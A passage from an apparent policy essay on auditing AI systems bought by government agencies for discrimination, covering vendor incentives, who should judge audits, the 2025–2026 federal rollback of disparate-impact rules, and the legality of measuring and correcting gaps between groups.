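A vendor that faces the same test repeatedly can learn the cases and tune its product to pass them, so the auditor has to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. The contract also has to define what triggers a new test. If it refers only to "major" updates, the vendor will decide which updates are major. The contract can avoid this by requiring an automatic test of every new version, and a fuller audit when the agency changes the cutoff or uses the system for a new purpose.

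### What gives a vendor a reason to comply

A vendor will accept an audit if government business is worth more than the cost of the audit and any repairs. If that cost is $300,000 and the vendor earns 20 cents of profit per dollar of public sales, it needs $1.5 million in public sales to break even. A company that sells counties $400,000 of software a year would do better to stop selling to them, unless it could also use the improvements elsewhere.

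Supporters of audits hope for that kind of spillover, but agencies tend to have the most leverage over companies that would produce the least of it. A company that makes software for parole boards must accept the government's terms because it has no private customers, which also means no private customers would benefit. Audits of a general-purpose chatbot would benefit many private customers, but the company selling it may hardly notice the loss of government sales. Some companies may still want government business for prestige. xAI, for example, charges each agency 42 cents for Grok, so revenue can't be its reason for supplying it.

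Spillover also depends on where the problem was. If the vendor improves a model that all its customers share, they all benefit, but if the agency raises a cutoff or retrains its caseworkers, the vendor's other customers don't. A vendor may also keep separate versions for government and private customers, although maintaining two costs money and a small firm would probably avoid it.

Contractors under Executive Order 11246 answered mainly to one federal office, while AI vendors may face government customers with opposing demands. A state might ask a vendor to reduce differences between groups, while a federal agency asks whether the vendor has altered its model to comply with state rules. The vendor could respond by dropping the change for everyone, so the federal purchase would undo the reduction even for customers who wanted it.

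The evidence for spillover is thin. Research on green buildings in California shows that public purchasing can influence private customers, and some vendors in New York published audits without having to, but neither shows that private customers have received fairer software because a government asked for it.

### An agency that judges its own purchase

After 1978, the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP) inspected contractors but did not buy from them. Under most AI rules, the agency that chooses and uses a system also decides whether it has passed. If a new system is expected to save $2 million a year, each month of delay costs the agency about $167,000. An unfavorable audit may also help claimants sue the agency. An OFCCP inspector who found discrimination at a factory faced neither problem.

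Before 1978, purchasing agencies seldom delayed an award to make a contractor fix a problem. That experience favors having another department hire the AI auditor and publish the report before anyone signs the contract. The purchasing agency could still buy a poor system, but it would have to explain why in public. There is a case for letting the agency judge the system itself, because it knows its program, holds the records and bears some of the cost when people who wrongly lose benefits appeal. But those costs arrive later and often fall on a different office.

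### What the government changed after April 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), on 23 April 2025. The order opposes liability for disparate impact, which is when a neutral rule produces unequal results, whatever the intent. It directed agencies to give enforcement of such liability a low priority, review pending cases and start repealing the regulations behind it. It doesn't mention AI or forbid anyone to measure results by group.

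Under Title VII, an employer can defend a practice that produces different outcomes by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The order therefore overstates the law when it claims that different outcomes create "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination and that businesses must balance their results by race to avoid lawsuits.

The largest changes so far concern Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination by recipients of federal money, including most state and local agencies. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did the same in July. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit aged-care providers, reports that the federal health department followed on 24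 July without asking for public comment. The Department of Transportation has issued a matching rule.

These changes affect many of the agencies that might buy AI for policing, schools or health benefits. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private individuals could not sue to enforce the Title VI rules on disparate impact, so only the federal government could enforce them. A police department that buys a biased prediction tool now faces no case under the Justice Department's Title VI rules unless someone can show that the bias was intentional. This gives the department less reason to look for bias and also encourages it to keep evidence of any bias out of its files.

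The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its credit rules on 22 April 2026, according to CFPB's *Regulations and policy*. The plaintiffs in National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) argue that this reverses fifty years of consistent interpretation. The plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Both companies test lending models for discrimination, so they have a financial interest in keeping the old rule, but their involvement also suggests that lenders paid for such tests partly because of liability.

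The main document on hiring is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion that rejected the Uniform Guidelines. It accepts disparate-impact claims only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House, for review, a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines.

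### Whether measuring by group is lawful

An audit that only measures results avoids most of the objections OFCCP raised against placement goals. The auditor records each person's group and the system's decision, and nobody gains or loses a benefit because of the count. OFCCP objected that the goals had no end date, but an audit requirement for an AI system ends when the agency stops using the system. The auditor can also report results for each group separately, including white people and men, instead of treating minorities as a single category.

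Reporting on every group has become more important legally. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard to prove intentional discrimination under Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that majority groups should be treated equally in disparate-impact claims too. If the Office is right, an audit that looked only for harm to minorities would miss some of the vendor's legal risk.

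The opinion accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, but it objects to making employers study their own results. The Uniform Guidelines required validation only for tests with an adverse impact. According to the opinion, however, an employer often can't know whether a test has one without a study, so the guidelines bring race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice. The Department of Justice made a similar complaint about Title VI, arguing that the risk of liability forces recipients of federal funding to pay for an impact analysis and then pressures them to act on race.

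Both complaints concern studies that organizations conduct to avoid liability. A contract clause that requires an audit but sets no passing score creates no liability for a gap, though the vendor will still worry about losing the sale if the number is bad. OFCCP argued that placement goals put the same kind of pressure on contractors, even though missing a goal carried no penalty. A court that accepted this argument about goals might also accept it about audits, but it is weaker when the audit measures errors, because a vendor can improve the number by reducing its system's errors.

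A clause requiring equal results would be much easier to challenge. In the faulty-claims example, the vendor could equalize the share of claims flagged only by overlooking more faulty claims in group B or flagging more claims in group A. The Office of Legal Counsel would probably call such a clause a racial-proportionality mandate. A limit on the false-flag rate would not require either change, because the rate is already 10% in both groups.

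The opinion also relies on the legal scholar Gail Heriot, who argues that disparate-impact law makes almost everything an employer does presumptively illegal, because nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. An auditor who compares enough groups will find that nearly every AI system does too. This is a good reason not to reject a system for just any gap, but it isn't a reason to avoid measuring how large the gaps are.

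### Changing a system to narrow a gap

Correcting a system raises harder legal questions than measuring it. The riskiest correction is a separate cutoff for each race, because two people with the same score can then get different decisions. Since 1991, Title VII has banned different cutoffs by race or sex on employment tests. An agency that used racial cutoffs to decide benefits claims would have to satisfy strict scrutiny, because it would be classifying claimants by race.

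Reducing errors is much safer. Suppose software wrongly flags 150 of every 1,000 honest claimants who learned English as adults and 50 of every 1,000 who grew up speaking it. If the vendor adds better examples of the first group's letters and that group's rate falls to 50 per 1,000, nobody else becomes more likely to lose a payment. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to changes that "balance down" a racial group, and this correction doesn't do that to any group. Hiring is different because an employer with one vacancy can't choose one applicant without rejecting another. A place on a housing waiting list is more like a job, so a correction there would be easier to challenge.

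A vendor falls between these cases if it has several equally accurate models and picks the one with the smallest gap. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that civil rights law already requires companies to make a reasonable search for such models. It argues that the 2023 ruling on Harvard's admissions doesn't prevent this, because the ruling rested on the Equal Protection Clause, which doesn't apply directly to private companies, and because it condemned the use of race as a "determinative tip" for individual applicants.

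The point about private companies helps little with public purchasing, because the Constitution binds the agency that writes the contract. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that strict scrutiny also applies when the government prompts a private party to consider race. The point about individuals is more useful, because a vendor that compares two models by their overall results gives no applicant extra credit for race, and the chosen model can then apply the same rule to everyone.

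Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, reaches a similar result for proxies, variables that closely track race, such as zip code or high school. Fagan argues that if two algorithms predict loan repayment equally well and only one uses zip codes, the other is the more equitable way to get the same result. The choice is harder when dropping zip codes slightly reduces accuracy. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 89% and the racial gap halves, someone has to decide whether the smaller gap justifies the lost accuracy, and Fagan says there is no clear legal test for using such variables.

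The timing of an audit may matter as much as its method. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this violated Title VII because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An audit before purchase fits that description because nobody has a result to lose yet. Correcting a system after it has ranked real applicants is closer to what New Haven did.

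The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view. It argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose was to alter the racial balance, which could rule out choosing a model for its smaller racial gap. It cites, among other authorities, Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision not to hear a challenge to a Virginia school board. The dissent isn't binding, and the Court's refusal to hear the case didn't decide the question either way.

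The opinion also seems to contradict itself. It says that an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact can support a strong inference of discrimination. An employer would therefore invite suspicion by rejecting the fairer of two equally good models, but could face a claim of intentional discrimination if it chose that model because of its racial effects. A vendor's safest course is probably to commit in writing, before testing, to correcting errors for any group and preferring the simpler or more accurate model. This can reduce gaps between groups without a racial target, though it won't remove every gap an auditor finds.

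Former EEOC leaders published a rebuttal on 1 July, which is summarized in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) by Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises employers. They argue that Title VII has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the intent. They add that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Antonin Scalia signed, and that it contains no evidence that the old interpretation pushes employers into race-based decisions. The firm points out that the opinion doesn't change the statute or bind the courts, and that workers can still sue.

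The rebuttal is more persuasive about current law than about where the Supreme Court is heading. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court took a voting-rights law that had also prohibited certain unequal results and limited it to cases that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The former officials correctly reply that *Callais* concerned race-based election districts, not employment, but the justices could apply the same reasoning to Title VII.

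Until they decide, an employer or vendor that finds a gap can face legal trouble whether or not it acts. People the system disadvantages may use the finding against a company that ignores the gap, and others may use it against a company that considers race when correcting it. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates decisions about whether to keep testing. An audit requirement would remove the option not to test, so a fair one would also have to specify for vendors which corrections the buyer will accept.

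States can still act. The National Law Review notes that state disparate-impact claims survive the opinion and that some states have strengthened theirs. But Executive Order 14281 directed the attorney general to look for federal laws that might override such state rules. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a July proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had already repealed. Courts usually give a government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, so a state is in a stronger position if it writes audit terms into its own contracts than if it regulates every company. The Equal Protection Clause would still apply, and a requirement to report and reduce errors would be easier to defend than a target for equal results.
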